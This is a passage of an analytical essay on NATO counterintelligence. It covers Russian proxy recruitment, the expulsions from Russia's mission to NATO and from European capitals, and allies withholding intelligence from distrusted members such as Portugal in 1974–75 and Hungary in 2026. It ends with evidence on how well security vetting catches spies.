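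Both studies count only convicted spies, and countries differ enormously in how often they prosecute. Estonia had 19 of the 70 convictions and Germany had eight, so Estonia's rate per person was more than a hundred times higher. Russia is certainly interested in Estonia, but its interest in Germany is unlikely to be so much smaller. Estonia's service probably searches harder for spies, and its government is more willing to prosecute them.

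Other governments may avoid a trial because it can reveal further secrets. The trial of Carsten L., a former unit head at the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, shows how laborious such proceedings can be. It began in December 2023, and the court has scheduled hearings until the end of June 2027, according to *Wenn es vor Gericht hoch her geht* (Stöber, 2026). When a BND colleague returned to the witness stand in November 2026 and approached an important part of the charges, the judges sent the public out.

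### Did paid proxies replace cleared officials?

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, European governments expelled more than 500 Russian diplomats, which made it harder for Russian intelligence officers to work under diplomatic cover. Russia then relied more on proxies, people outside government who carry out tasks for money. Many of them have no access to secrets and know little about who employs them.

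Recruitment can happen entirely online. Russian intelligence uses automated Telegram accounts, including one called "Privet Bot", to offer young Europeans cryptocurrency for sabotage or for watching a site. In Poland, it asked ordinary criminals to spy on military equipment bound for Ukraine. Elina Elveborg Lindskog, who led the 2026 Swedish study, said Russian intelligence doesn't care whether some of these recruits get caught.

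The war seems to have increased Russia's use of proxies, but the practice began before the 2022 invasion. In London, six Bulgarians who had no connection with the Sofia ring received prison sentences totalling more than 50 years for spying for Russia (CPS, *Members of Russian spy ring jailed for more than 50 years*). One of them pleaded guilty to a charge covering August 2020 to February 2023 (Judiciary of England and Wales, *R v Roussev and others*, 2025).

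German courts have since handled a series of such cases, with mixed results:

- A Munich court sentenced a man named Dieter S. to six years for spying and for planning attacks on military infrastructure, The Insider's *Munich court convicts man of spying and plotting sabotage for Russia* reported.
- In August 2026 a Stuttgart court gave a Ukrainian man 15 months for posting parcels with GPS trackers to Ukraine, which were meant to scout out targets for sabotage. It acquitted two others (Muller (2026), in *German court convicts Ukrainian man over Russia parcel plot*).
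- In October 2026 a group was convicted of damaging cars with builders' foam and leaving stickers of Robert Habeck, a Green politician, shortly before a federal election. Much pointed to a Russian client, but there was no proof (n-tv's *Mutmaßliche "Wegwerf-Agenten" verurteilt* (2026)).

A recruit who never learns the client's name cannot give it to the police, which may be as useful to Russia as the low price.

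Proxies can be valuable to Russia without access to secrets. Photography was the most common method in the 2026 study, and a man with a phone beside a railway can record a shipment of tanks as well as a defence ministry official can. But to get NATO plans or find out what the alliance knows about Russian forces, Russia still needs a cleared official or a way into the computer systems.

There is some evidence that Russia has kept looking for such officials. Prosecutors accuse Carsten L. and a businessman whom the BND had used as an informant of passing BND secrets to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, in 2022. The two allegedly received several hundred thousand euros, many times what Biot was promised. In August 2026 Sweden's security service announced that it had stopped an operation in which Russian officers had recruited an agent from a foreign diplomatic mission (Haglund 2026,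 *Säpo*). Brandon Tyner, the American officer arrested near Gloucester in November, is a more recent suspect.

The Swedish researchers concluded that quick, opportunistic recruitment complements long-term infiltration. That is the most plausible reading, though the loss of so many embassy-based officers may well have reduced the number of officials Russia can cultivate. Conviction figures are not yet enough to settle the question, because they run only to 2024 and a good spy can work for years before anyone notices. An official recruited in 2023 who went undetected for about ten years, as Metsavas did, would be arrested in about 2033.

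## What did expelling Russian mission officers achieve?

Until 2021, Russia had a mission to NATO in Brussels, and the alliance concluded that some of the mission's staff were intelligence officers. NATO had let them in for diplomatic reasons and no member state had given them security clearance, so better vetting could not have kept them out.

The mission dated from a friendlier period. NATO and Russia established diplomatic relations when both declared that they were no longer enemies, according to Felgenhauer in *Moscow severs diplomatic relations with NATO*. Their ambassadors and ministers met in the NATO-Russia Council, and the mission's staff handled contacts between meetings. NATO had a smaller presence in Moscow, with an information office and, from 2002, a liaison mission at the Belgian embassy.

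### Accreditation and expulsion

Accreditation is NATO's acceptance of a named person as a member of a foreign mission. Unlike a security clearance, it involves no judgement about loyalty, since everyone expects a Russian diplomat to work for Russia. Accreditation gave the Russian mission's staff what NATO described as "formerly extensive access" to its headquarters, according to IBTimes' *NATO Limits Russian Diplomats' Access*. Even without seeing a classified paper, an intelligence officer who could move around the building might learn who worked on which subject and who liked to talk.

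A 1994 treaty, published on NATO's website, requires Belgium, the host state, to give foreign missions to the alliance the same immunities as embassies. The treaty has applied to Belgium since March 1997, according to Verdragenbank's *Agreement on the Status of Missions and Representatives of Third States*. Belgian courts therefore could not try a Russian mission officer for spying unless Moscow waived the officer's immunity. Riehle (2023), in *Soviet and Russian Diplomatic Expulsions*, notes that governments never waive immunity in espionage cases. The host state can only declare the diplomat *persona non grata* (unwelcome) and order them to leave.

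NATO cannot order anyone out of Belgium because it has no territory of its own. It can withdraw a person's accreditation, which ends their role at the alliance. The 1994 treaty contains no procedure for what happens next, so Belgium has to use its ordinary powers over foreign diplomats. Headlines about NATO "expelling" Russians usually treat NATO's decision and Belgium's as one.

### How the mission shrank

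| Date | NATO's decision | Size of the mission |
|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | Withdrew two accreditations | About 50 staff |
| April 2014 | Let only four people enter without an escort | No limit announced |
| April 2015 | Set a ceiling for partner countries' missions | At most 30 |
| March 2018 | Withdrew seven accreditations and refused three | At most 20 |
| October 2021 | Withdrew eight accreditations and abolished two vacant posts | At most 10 |

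On 29 April 2009, NATO withdrew the accreditation of two officers at Russia's mission in response to Herman Simm's conviction in Estonia two months earlier. They were Viktor Kochukov, who ran the mission's political desk, and Vasily Chizhov, its executive secretary and the son of Russia's ambassador to the European Union. NATO and Russia resumed formal contacts the same day, after the 2008 war in Georgia. NATO sources said that neither man had been directly involved with Simm, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *NATO Expels Two Russian Diplomats* (2009).

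Simm was already in prison, so expelling the Russian officers could not disrupt his contact with the SVR and was mainly a punishment. An Estonian official wondered whom Russia could expel in return, since NATO had hardly anyone in Moscow. Russia expelled two Canadian diplomats who worked at NATO's office there, according to RNZ's *Russia expels Canadian diplomats* (2009).

In April 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, NATO suspended practical cooperation with Russia and restricted the Russian mission's access to NATO headquarters. The ambassador, his deputy and two support staff could still enter unescorted, but NATO staff had to register and accompany all other visitors from the mission. The mission remained larger than the delegations of several member states.

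NATO presented its 2015 limit of 30 people per delegation as a "practical measure" that applied to all 41 partner countries, according to Ahram Online's *NATO downsizing Russian delegation*. Russia was believed to be the only partner above the limit. Western officials said in the Atlantic Council's *NATO Reduces Size of Russian Delegation After Internal Reports of Espionage* that the decision followed a confidential assessment by NATO's Civilian Intelligence Committee that intelligence agents had been working in the Russian delegation. The officials thought a smaller delegation would make the problem easier to manage but would not remove it.

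Russia had nine months to comply with the ceiling and chose which staff to keep, so it could have sent home real diplomats and kept every spy. The mission's size before the cut was also disputed. UNIAN's *NATO kicks out Russian spies but revives Kremlin hotline* reports that Moscow counted 37 accredited people, a diplomat from a member state counted 61, and other NATO sources put the figure as high as 90.

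In March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, and his daughter with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain and its allies blamed Russia. NATO withdrew accreditation from seven staff at Russia's mission, refused three pending applications and cut the mission's maximum size from 30 to 20. More than 25 allies and partners had already expelled over 140 Russian officials. Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg told reporters that NATO's measures and the national expulsions together would leave Russia with "a reduced capability to do intelligence work" (NATO). According to the Belgian Prime Minister's office, Belgium's government made its own decision to remove one diplomat accredited to Belgium.

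On 6 October 2021 NATO withdrew the accreditation of eight people it called "undeclared Russian intelligence officers". Governments sometimes tell a host which of their diplomats work in intelligence, so that the two sides' services can talk. An undeclared officer poses as an ordinary diplomat. Stoltenberg said the decision was based on intelligence and not linked to any particular event (NATO).

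A British official told VOA (2021) that the Czech Republic, which blamed Russia for a fatal 2014 explosion at a weapons depot, had also been pressing NATO to shrink the mission.

Russia responded by closing the mission. On 18 October, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said NATO had left Russia with "practically no conditions for elementary diplomatic work", according to DW's *Russia suspends mission to NATO* (2021). The mission was to stop work around 1 November. Russia also closed NATO's two offices in Moscow, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Shutters NATO Missions Over Delegation Expulsions* (2021).

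### How many officials did European countries expel after 2022?

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, less than four months after it closed the mission. Within six weeks, 29 countries had expelled nearly 500 Russian officials. Riehle counted more than 700 expulsions from 34 countries, mostly in Europe, by late 2023. In October 2024, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said more than 750 had been expelled from Europe alone, according to the BBC's *Russia on mission to cause mayhem on UK streets, warns MI5*.

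In November 2022 McCallum said that European countries had expelled over 600 Russian officials, of whom more than 400 were judged to be spies (ThePrint). The rest, up to a third, may have been ordinary diplomats or unidentified intelligence officers. Two years later, when the total had grown, he said that "a great majority" of those expelled were spies.

Belgium's expulsions mattered most to NATO headquarters. In March 2022 the government gave 21 staff at the Russian embassy and Antwerp consulate 15 days to leave, according to Belga News Agency's *Belgium expels 21 Russian diplomats for espionage*. A week later it expelled 19 members of Russia's mission to the European Union, whom VSquare describes as probable undercover intelligence officers.

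A Belgian security source said that each Russian spy normally had to cultivate and handle at least three people, according to Albanian Daily News' *Unmasked*. If all 40 were spies who met that target, Belgium broke up about 120 relationships, though many may have been only social. Belgium's security service had opened files on several people whom Russia seemed to be targeting, including a Belgian colonel with a high-level NATO clearance. The colonel's file shows what kind of access the Russians wanted, but it does not mean that the colonel did anything wrong.

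### Did the expulsions damage Russian networks?

European security services say the expulsions weakened Russian intelligence. McCallum called the 2022 expulsions the "most significant strategic blow" against Russian intelligence in recent European history. Richard Moore, then head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, said in July 2022 that they had halved Russia's ability to spy in Europe. Both men had access to secret evidence, but their services had an interest in showing that the policy worked. It is unclear how MI6 arrived at "half", and expelled officers are easier to count than secrets Russia failed to obtain.

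Their claim is still plausible. An embassy officer can invite officials to lunch, pay an existing agent and send reports home through protected channels. A replacement needs time to learn the city and earn the agents' trust. Porvali agrees in *Russian human intelligence in a new environment* that the expulsions weakened Russia's networks and made it harder to meet agents.

The main doubt is how long the effect lasts. Riehle treats the threat from a foreign intelligence service as a product of its intent, capability and opportunity. Expelling an officer reduces the opportunity, but the service still wants the information and usually still has people who can collect it. During the Cold War, Moscow replaced expelled officers with new ones, whom local counterintelligence had to identify from scratch.

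Riehle's best example is France's expulsion of 47 Soviet officials in 1983, after a KGB officer had given France thousands of pages on Soviet efforts to steal Western technology. Other countries expelled nearly 150 more in the following weeks. The expulsions wrecked the KGB's collection of scientific secrets in Europe, but by 1991 two defectors had revealed that the KGB had replaced its officers and rebuilt the effort. One of them, who defected in Belgium, exposed officers who had handled an agent recruited as early as 1967, so at least one Soviet source had apparently outlasted the expulsions.

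In 1985, Denmark's security service recommended expelling eleven KGB officers. The government let them stay because it thought it wiser to watch and obstruct known spies than to wait for unknown ones.

Allies have since made it harder to replace an expelled officer. McCallum said Britain and its allies were refusing diplomatic visas to people they considered Russian spies. In 2018 and 2021, NATO cut the mission's maximum size by the number of places it had emptied, so Russia could not refill them. These limits probably had more effect than the removals. After the 2009 case, by contrast, no ceiling stopped Russia from sending two new officers.

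Even so, European governments were still finding Russian diplomats to expel in 2026:

- Italy expelled two in July, according to Euronews' *Italy expels two Russian diplomats accused of spying, minister says* (2026).
- Hungary expelled ten in September, according to Seres, in *Ébredeznek az alvó orosz ügynökök*.
- Austria ordered out four in October, including one from Russia's mission to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, according to The Insider's *Austria to expel four Russian diplomats on suspicion of espionage* (2026).
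- Cyprus had expelled two by late November, according to The Insider's *Cyprus expels two Russian diplomats suspected of espionage* (2026).

Some of these 18 people may have been replacements, and others may have been in place since before the invasion. Either way, Russia was still using diplomatic cover.

The expulsions from national capitals probably did more to protect NATO's secrets than the cuts to Russia's mission at NATO headquarters. None of the four officials convicted since 2014 (Carvalhão Gil, Metsavas, Biot and Thomas H.) is known to have dealt with that mission. Biot met an employee of the Russian embassy in Rome and Thomas H. went to a consulate in Bonn, so closing the mission in Brussels would not have affected either contact.

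### How did Moscow adapt?

Russia can also use illegals, such as Simm's second handler, instead of diplomats. Oleksandr Danylyuk, an expert on Russian special services, spoke of a "renaissance for illegals" in RUSI's *'Renaissance of illegals'* (2024). *Constrained yet Dangerous* (Hosaka, 2026), a study of Russian intelligence in wartime, also places them "at the forefront" of the services' adaptation. Illegals keep their cover when a government expels diplomats, but they have no immunity, so police can arrest them. Building a false life also takes years, so Russia could not quickly replace hundreds of embassy officers this way.

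Officers can also travel to meet their agents. During the Cold War, some expelled KGB officers moved to East Berlin and visited West Germany from there. In 2014 Poland expelled Eduard Shishmakov, a Russian military attaché. Polish officials later recognised him as the "Eduard Shirokov" named in connection with an attempted coup in Montenegro, where he had no diplomatic cover. In 2023 Riehle knew of no public case of an officer expelled over Ukraine who had turned up elsewhere, so there is little evidence that this has become common.

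Russian intelligence can also use other countries as bases. In July 2026 Japan acknowledged that it needed to counter foreign intelligence better. The New York Times had reported that Russia had turned the country into a "den of spies" and a key source of weapons components, according to The Moscow Times' *Japan Admits Need to Counter Espionage After Russian ‘Den of Spies’ Report* (2026). This shows Russian activity outside Europe, but not that the expulsions caused it, and obtaining weapons components is different from obtaining NATO's plans.

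Russia has also relied more on proxies recruited online. CNA (2025), an American research organisation, attributes this partly to the loss of officers and partly to Russia's growing demand for sabotage and intelligence. Few of these amateurs could spend years befriending a colonel, so this reliance supports the claim that the expulsions hurt Russian intelligence.

Yet the expulsions may have done less lasting damage than it seemed in 2022. Agentura.ru's *How the Ukraine War Has Changed the Game for the Kremlin’s Operatives* warns that Russian intelligence activity in Europe may be a much greater threat than people assumed early in the war. The evidence conflicts, most likely because Russia recovered its ability to cause trouble faster than its ability to cultivate well-placed officials, though public sources cannot confirm this.

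### What did the expulsions cost?

Governments that expel Russian mission officers usually lose diplomats of their own. In April 2022, Russia expelled 21 Belgian diplomats, the same number Belgium had expelled from the Russian embassy and consulate, according to Belga News Agency's *Russia expels 21 Belgian diplomats*. Such exchanges leave a country with fewer people in Moscow who can talk to officials, help its citizens or collect intelligence.

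What NATO lost is harder to judge. In 2018, reporters asked Stoltenberg whether a smaller Russian mission would make dialogue harder, and he said 20 diplomats were enough. After 2021 there were none, but there was already little dialogue by then. The NATO-Russia Council had not met since July 2019, and Stoltenberg said Russia had not responded positively to invitations. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) argued that relations had in effect been broken off since 2014 and that senior officials were doing no serious business with each other.

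A mission can still be useful when relations are bad, because diplomats who know one another can quickly explain a stray aircraft or an alarming exercise. Some other channels for this remained after the closure. Officials pointed to a hotline between Russia's chief of general staff and NATO's supreme commander in Europe, and to meetings between Stoltenberg and Lavrov, according to APA's *NATO will still seek channels with Russia despite spy dispute* (2021).

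The mission had still not resumed work in February 2026. Russia's ambassador to Belgium, Denis Gonchar, said his embassy remained the emergency point of contact with NATO and that diplomatic and military contacts were sporadic and mainly aimed at calming specific incidents, according to NAMPA's *Russia's Contacts With NATO Maintained, But Remain Sporadic* (2026). Gonchar was speaking to a Russian state agency, but his account fits the arrangements NATO officials described in 2021.

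Russia still has a mission to the European Union in Brussels, and a Russian officer accredited there can invite a NATO official to lunch. Later that month the EU decided to limit the mission to 40 staff, four times the last ceiling on the mission to NATO, according to Report's *Kallas* (2026). In October, EU governments were considering tighter restrictions and checks on Russian diplomats, according to Euronews' *EU mulls tougher restrictions on Russian diplomats over hybrid threats* (2026).

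## What do allies do when they distrust a member government?

Expelling Russian intelligence officers does little good if an allied minister is willing to pass information to Moscow. Vetting doesn't help much either, because each state would be judging its own leaders.

The North Atlantic Treaty lets a member leave on a year's notice but has no procedure for suspending or expelling one. Because NATO governments decide by consensus, a distrusted government could block a formal decision against itself. Allies therefore rely mostly on methods that do not need that government's agreement.

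### How can an ally withhold information?

Suppose Norway learns where Russia will send its submarines next month, and suspects that the government of another ally, Country X, passes secrets to Moscow. Norway's simplest choice is to keep the intelligence out of NATO's system. Originator control allows this, and Norway does not have to explain its decision. Country X may never learn that the intelligence exists, but the other 30 allies do not get it either.

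Norway can instead send the report to selected allies with a national caveat, a marking that limits which nationalities may read it. NOFORN is one such caveat, and others list the countries whose nationals may read the report. A caveat is hard to hide in an office with staff from several countries, where an officer from Country X may notice colleagues discussing a report he has not seen.

Two allies with a bilateral security agreement, such as the one between Britain and Portugal (UK government, 2025), can exchange secrets more discreetly, without putting them into NATO's registries.

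If Norway wants several allies to act on its report, it can call a meeting of the governments it trusts to agree on a position before the full alliance meets. But only the full alliance can take a NATO decision, so Country X will eventually hear the proposal and may object.

When a distrusted government has to attend, the other allies can keep the talks formal. Their ministers read out prepared positions and don't reveal their sources, doubts or the compromises they would accept. This requires no rule or announcement, but trusted allies also hear less.

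### Portugal in 1974 and 1975

In April 1974 army officers overthrew Portugal's dictatorship. Álvaro Cunhal, leader of the Portuguese Communist Party, which had close ties to Moscow, joined the provisional government as a minister without portfolio. Portugal was a member of the Nuclear Planning Group, the committee in which allies discuss NATO's nuclear weapons. The group was due to meet in Rome on 7 November.

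The US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, did not want Portugal present at NATO's nuclear discussions. The ATOMAL rules already let the United States restrict its own nuclear documents, but a Portuguese minister attending the meeting would still have heard the discussion. *Um envolvimento de “baixa intensidade”*, a Portuguese study based largely on American archives, describes how Kissinger achieved this.

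On 22 October he told his staff that he could not see how a government with communists in it could belong to the group. Arthur Hartman, a senior aide, reported that the European allies agreed Portugal should stay away, but some wanted to avoid a confrontation by postponing the meeting until after the Portuguese elections. Hartman thought there would be no problem if the Portuguese withdrew. If they refused, he suggested moving the meeting to Brussels and delaying it.

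Two days later Kissinger asked the West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, to support a postponement. He then sent a message to Portugal's president, Francisco da Costa Gomes, asking him to withdraw Portugal from the group on his own initiative. Kissinger mentioned a recent inquiry into NATO's security, which had recommended keeping Portugal out of the group and away from documents on nuclear weapons. Costa Gomes agreed. He said he did not want to embarrass "our American friends" and would instruct his ambassador to NATO to pull out.

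The allies had no procedure for suspending a member, but they did not have to vote against one that had already withdrawn from the discussions. Costa Gomes could also present the withdrawal as his own decision.

Kissinger told Genscher that his concern went beyond the security of NATO's information, and that Portugal's leaders should not think they could keep communists in government without consequences. He feared that other allies with large communist parties would follow Portugal's example. In the study's account of these messages, he did not accuse Portugal of leaking anything.

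Some Portuguese officials shared the American suspicions. In November Costa Gomes's chief of staff, Lieutenant Colonel Ferreira da Cunha, gave a visiting American diplomat a copy of a proposed agreement between Portugal and the Soviet Union. Ferreira da Cunha asked for a direct channel to Washington because he thought communists had infiltrated the Portuguese foreign ministry. An ally that distrusts a member government can therefore also use a bilateral channel to reach people it trusts inside that government.

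The restrictions went beyond the Nuclear Planning Group. In March 1975, after a failed right-wing coup had pushed Portugal further to the left, Kissinger's advisers reviewed the options in the State Department's *Telegram 61177/Tosec 726*. They wrote that NATO, at American initiative, had already cut Portugal off from COSMIC and nuclear-related material. If a more radical government wanted to remain a full member, they expected NATO to gradually exclude it from more planning and intelligence work.

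The advisers warned that Portugal might obstruct political consultations or leak the Council's discussions. The allies would have to judge a member by its internal politics, and the advisers thought this "new and uncomfortable role" could divide the alliance. France and Greece had already left parts of NATO's military work, and the advisers foresaw more informal subgroups and partial exclusions that would weaken the alliance's institutions. If Portugal left NATO altogether, the United States could also lose the use of its air base in the Azores.

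The State Department's *Portugal, 1973–1976* records that Kissinger asked President Gerald Ford on 27 March, "What do we do if this kind of government wants to stay in NATO?" Kissinger thought the United States would probably have to drive Portugal out, but he had no legal way to do it.

The British government took a softer line in public. On 6 August a member of parliament asked whether Portugal was still receiving NATO's official documents. The foreign secretary, James Callaghan, replied that Portugal had affirmed its loyalty and "is being treated as a full member of NATO", according to Hansard (1975). He didn't say which documents Portugal received. The allies may have restored some access since March, or Callaghan may have chosen to leave out the restrictions. He added that the allies should not give up the battle for democracy in Portugal before they had to. That aim was a good reason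 not to humiliate the country in public.

Portugal stayed in NATO, and its democratic parties became firmly attached to the alliance. *Portuguese Defence Policy*, by Vasconcelos, attributes this to the communists' attempt to take power, which rallied their opponents around the alliance. Vasconcelos also describes later Portuguese resentment of the allies over matters such as their lack of support in the African wars and too little help with modernising the armed forces, but he does not list the nuclear exclusion among these grievances. The exclusion was probably easier to forgive because it was discreet and because Washington announced an economic aid programme for Portugal about six weeks after Costa Gomes agreed to withdraw.

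### Hungary and the European Union

In 1974, the allies worried about Communists in Portugal's cabinet. In Hungary, they worried about a right-wing prime minister, Viktor Orbán, who had stayed on good terms with the Kremlin after Russia invaded Ukraine. Hungary belongs to both NATO and the European Union, and the best-known allegations against his government concern the EU.

On 21 March 2026 the Washington Post reported that Hungary's foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, regularly called his Russian counterpart, Sergei Lavrov, during breaks in EU meetings. Its sources were unnamed current or former EU security officials. They said he told Lavrov what the ministers had discussed and suggested what could be done about it (Hallam, 2026, *EU reacts to 'concerning' report of Hungarian leak to Russia*).

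Such calls could be useful to Moscow even if no one handed over classified documents. At a meeting on 23 February, for example, EU governments discussed new sanctions against Russia and a €90 billion loan to Ukraine. If Russia learned early which companies the sanctions would hit, those companies could move their money. Russia could also put pressure on any governments it learned were hesitating.

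Szijjártó dismissed the report as "fake news" and "senseless conspiracy theories". Orbán said someone had wiretapped his foreign minister and ordered the justice minister to investigate, although the Washington Post had not mentioned wiretapping. His complaint did not address what Szijjártó had told Lavrov in the calls. Another minister, János Bóka, called the story a desperate reaction to the government's gains in the campaign for the 12 April election.

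The European Commission asked Hungary for an explanation without treating the allegation as proven. Diplomats told Politico that the EU was limiting the flow of confidential material to Hungary but would not respond formally before the election because doing so might affect the result (*EU limits sensitive data sharing with Hungary over Russia leak fears*, 2026).

Individual leaders had already become more guarded. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said he spoke at meetings only when strictly necessary and said no more than he had to. Several diplomats told the Kyiv Independent that they also limited what they said, or that participants assumed Moscow would learn what was discussed (*Suspected leaks to Moscow rattle EU*).

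Officials disagreed about why European leaders increasingly met in smaller groups. One told Politico that disloyal members were the main reason most of the relevant diplomacy had moved to groups such as the Weimar alliance of France, Germany and Poland. Two diplomats told the Kyiv Independent that these groups existed to align countries with shared interests, not to bypass anyone. Many of the groups are older than the quarrel with those members, so leaders probably found a new use for meetings they would have held anyway.

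None of this removed Hungary from the formal meetings where all 27 governments take part and the EU makes its decisions. Unlike NATO, the EU has a procedure against a member that violates its basic values. Article 7 of its treaty allows the EU to suspend a member's voting rights, and Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, wanted to advance the procedure. But all the other governments must agree before the EU can suspend those rights, and the member's ministers may still be able to hear the discussions afterward.

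### Hungary and NATO

NATO officials were less alarmed. The reports from the EU had raised the question of whether Hungary's delegation could endanger NATO's military planning, according to European Pravda's *Media* (2026), which relayed a Euractiv article. One NATO source said the allegations had caused little surprise at headquarters, but another said Hungary had always been "a lot more responsible" in NATO than in the EU. A NATO diplomat thought Hungary wanted to protect its place in the alliance's collective defence and tried to keep its NATO policy separate from its disputes with Brussels.

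The same diplomat acknowledged that allies did not discuss some operational plans on Ukraine in front of Hungarian officials. The main reason given was that Hungary took no part in the military aid and training the plans concerned. This is an ordinary use of the need-to-know rule, but it may also have been convenient, because it let allies withhold the plans without accusing Hungary of anything.

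Before NATO's summit in Vilnius in July 2023, some allies reportedly kept to formal statements while Hungary's representatives were in the room and met without them to discuss what the summit could achieve. Even if this account is right, it doesn't show that NATO stopped sending Hungary documents. Fear of leaks may not have been the only motive. Hungary was one of the main opponents of Ukraine's path to membership, a central issue at Vilnius, so other governments also had a diplomatic reason to settle their position first.

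NATO had a stronger reason than the EU to keep Hungary informed. It cannot plan Hungary's defence without telling Hungarian officers where troops would arrive, which roads they would use and where they would store ammunition. Withholding these plans would protect them from a possible leak but make Hungary harder to defend.

### What changed after Hungary's election?

Orbán lost the April election to Péter Magyar's Tisza party, which had promised to immediately investigate Szijjártó's links with Russia. Magyar condemned Russia's aggression, though he too was reluctant to help Ukraine with weapons, according to Meduza's *Hungary expels 10 Russian diplomats* (2026).

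On 8 September Hungary's new foreign minister, Anita Orbán, announced that ten members of Russia's diplomatic mission had to leave because of activities unacceptable for diplomats. Hungary had not expelled a Russian diplomat since 2018 and had stayed out of the mass expulsions after the 2022 invasion, according to The Insider's *Hungary expels Russian diplomats for the first time since 2018* (2026). Russian officers could therefore work from an embassy in Budapest while other EU governments expelled hundreds of their colleagues.

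When Hungary ordered ten Russian diplomats to leave, the minister did not specify what they had done, according to ABC News' *Hungary orders 10 Russian diplomats to leave country over 'unacceptable' activities* (2026). She said Hungary was not breaking off relations with Russia. Moscow responded a few weeks later by expelling staff from Hungary's embassy and consulates, according to Euronews' *Russia expels Hungarian diplomats as Budapest breaks with Orbán era* (2026).

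Allies could learn something about the new government's intentions from the expulsions, but less about whether they could trust its security services. On 4 December Magyar said an internal review had found that these services had worked for political ends under Viktor Orbán. The main service, the Constitution Protection Office, had spied on government critics and the opposition without justification, and had illegally gathered information on business people, public figures and influencers, according to Veridica's *Viktor Orban ar fi folosit serviciile secrete maghiare în scopuri politice*.

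The review also covered a case from July 2025, when the authorities questioned two IT specialists linked to Tisza, then in opposition, over alleged child abuse material. Police found none on their devices but found signs of an operation to break into the party's computer system. Magyar called for the services to be thoroughly evaluated and then rebuilt. He hoped that parliament's national security committee would declassify parts of the report.

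Magyar said the review concerned spying on Hungarians, not leaks to Moscow. He is describing his political opponents, so publishing the findings would help outsiders judge his claims. The findings still matter to NATO, because a service that spies on the opposition to please a prime minister might also grant his friends security clearances too easily or find reasons to deny them to his critics.

Rebuilding the intelligence services will not restore the allies' trust at once. Replacing experienced officers could weaken the services, as it did in Poland, while keeping them would leave in place people who carried out the old government's orders. Some allies may also be slow to trust the services again because they remember the Laborc appointment.

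### Can allies hold back information from the United States?

Portugal and Hungary produce a small part of NATO's intelligence. Withholding information from the United States is much riskier than withholding it from either of them, because most allies receive more American intelligence than they could replace.

In October 2025 the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services, Erik Akerboom and Peter Reesink, told the newspaper de Volkskrant that they had become more careful about what they shared with Washington and sometimes held information back. They were concerned that the American government might use intelligence for political purposes or in ways that violated human rights. They said they still worked well with their American counterparts.

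Unlike the concern about Hungary, the allies' concern about the United States did not depend on believing that a minister was calling Moscow. A Dutch service might trust an American analyst completely and still worry about what the White House would do with the report. An American security clearance cannot settle that worry, because it covers only the individual analyst.

The Dutch approach was also narrower than the restrictions on Portugal, which lost access to whole categories of NATO material. A service can decide report by report, withholding a source's name or a detail about a suspect while passing on the rest. The allies could not cut the United States off from whole categories of material, since the most sensitive nuclear information is largely American and an American general commands NATO's forces in Europe.

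A small service also has to consider how Washington might respond. If the United States sent fewer satellite pictures or intercepted messages, the Netherlands would probably lose more than it had protected. Akerboom and Reesink accepted some of that risk by speaking publicly, perhaps hoping that a warning would have more effect than silence.

### Is withholding worth the cost?

Withholding information works best when few people need it. An ally that has the name of an agent in Moscow loses little by keeping it from the other 31 governments. Withholding works less well when all the allies have to make a decision together. Leaving a distrusted government out of early talks on sanctions gives Russia less time to prepare, but that government still learns of the proposal when it has to vote, and can pass it on then.

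Secrecy can also lead to worse decisions. When Tusk said as little as possible to keep his views from Moscow, 25 other governments heard less too. The excluded state may also know something useful. Hungary borders Ukraine, so a group planning to move supplies to Ukraine without asking Hungarian officials could overlook a closed railway line or a legal obstacle.

An excluded government can retaliate by refusing its consent, as Kissinger's advisers feared Portugal would. Hungary was already blocking decisions on Ukraine before the March 2026 reports, so the other EU members may have thought that excluding it carried little further risk. Allies have more reason to be careful with a government that has so far cooperated in NATO, so Hungary's better conduct there is a good argument for the milder treatment it received.

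Withholding intelligence also affects people whom nobody suspects. Allies could exclude a Hungarian colonel with a clean record and a valid COSMIC TOP SECRET clearance from a meeting because of a phone call his foreign minister reportedly made. This is unfair to the colonel, but it can be sensible because his government could order him to report what he heard.

Restricting a member's access to secrets is usually justified despite these drawbacks when the risk is serious and urgent, especially if the allies withhold only specific information and don't change the state's place in the alliance. Portugal is the most encouraging example, though Portuguese democrats did more to solve the problem than the exclusion did.

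Because there is no formal procedure, allies can withhold information quickly and quietly, but mistakes are hard to correct. An ally can act on a rumour without showing its evidence to the accused government. There is also no clear point at which the withholding should stop. After the April election, no NATO body could declare Hungary trustworthy again on behalf of all the allies. Magyar's government can raise the matter in the Council, but each ally will decide for itself when to send Hungary its own reports and invite its officials to private meetings.

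## How often does vetting catch a spy?

NATO allies depend on vetting to keep individual spies away from shared secrets, even when they trust one another's governments. No member is known to publish how often its vetting catches spies, and the rate would be very hard to calculate.

### What can a background check find?

A background check can find past conduct that left a record or a witness. If Maja, the radar engineer, is loyal now but will decide to spy in four years, investigators have nothing to find.

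Vetting officers can assess the risk of a future decision to spy only by looking for traits that might make it more likely, such as debt, dishonesty or ties to a hostile state. Such forecasts are unreliable. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the scientific evidence, questions whether past drug use, or a lie about it, predicts spying at all.

### What did American spies have in common?

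In 1986 the US Department of Defense set up a research centre on personnel security in response to the capture of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had spied for 20 years. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses the centre's database of Americans who spied to compare 209 of them. Most had been convicted, but a few had fled, died or made a deal with prosecutors.

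Herbig counts 186 of the 209 as classic espionage offenders, meaning they passed protected national security information to a foreign government or tried to. The rest leaked to the press, broke export laws or committed related offences. The table shows what access the 186 had when they began spying.

| Access when the spying began | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Held a clearance | 134 | 72% |
| Used an accomplice's access | 20 | 11% |
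| Relied on a clearance they used to hold | 10 | 5% |
| No clearance | 13 | 7% |
| Unknown | 9 | 5% |

At least 72% therefore began spying while they held a clearance. The share is high because people with clearances are the ones with access to secrets. It isn't the failure rate of vetting, which also depends on how many would-be spies the vetters turned away.

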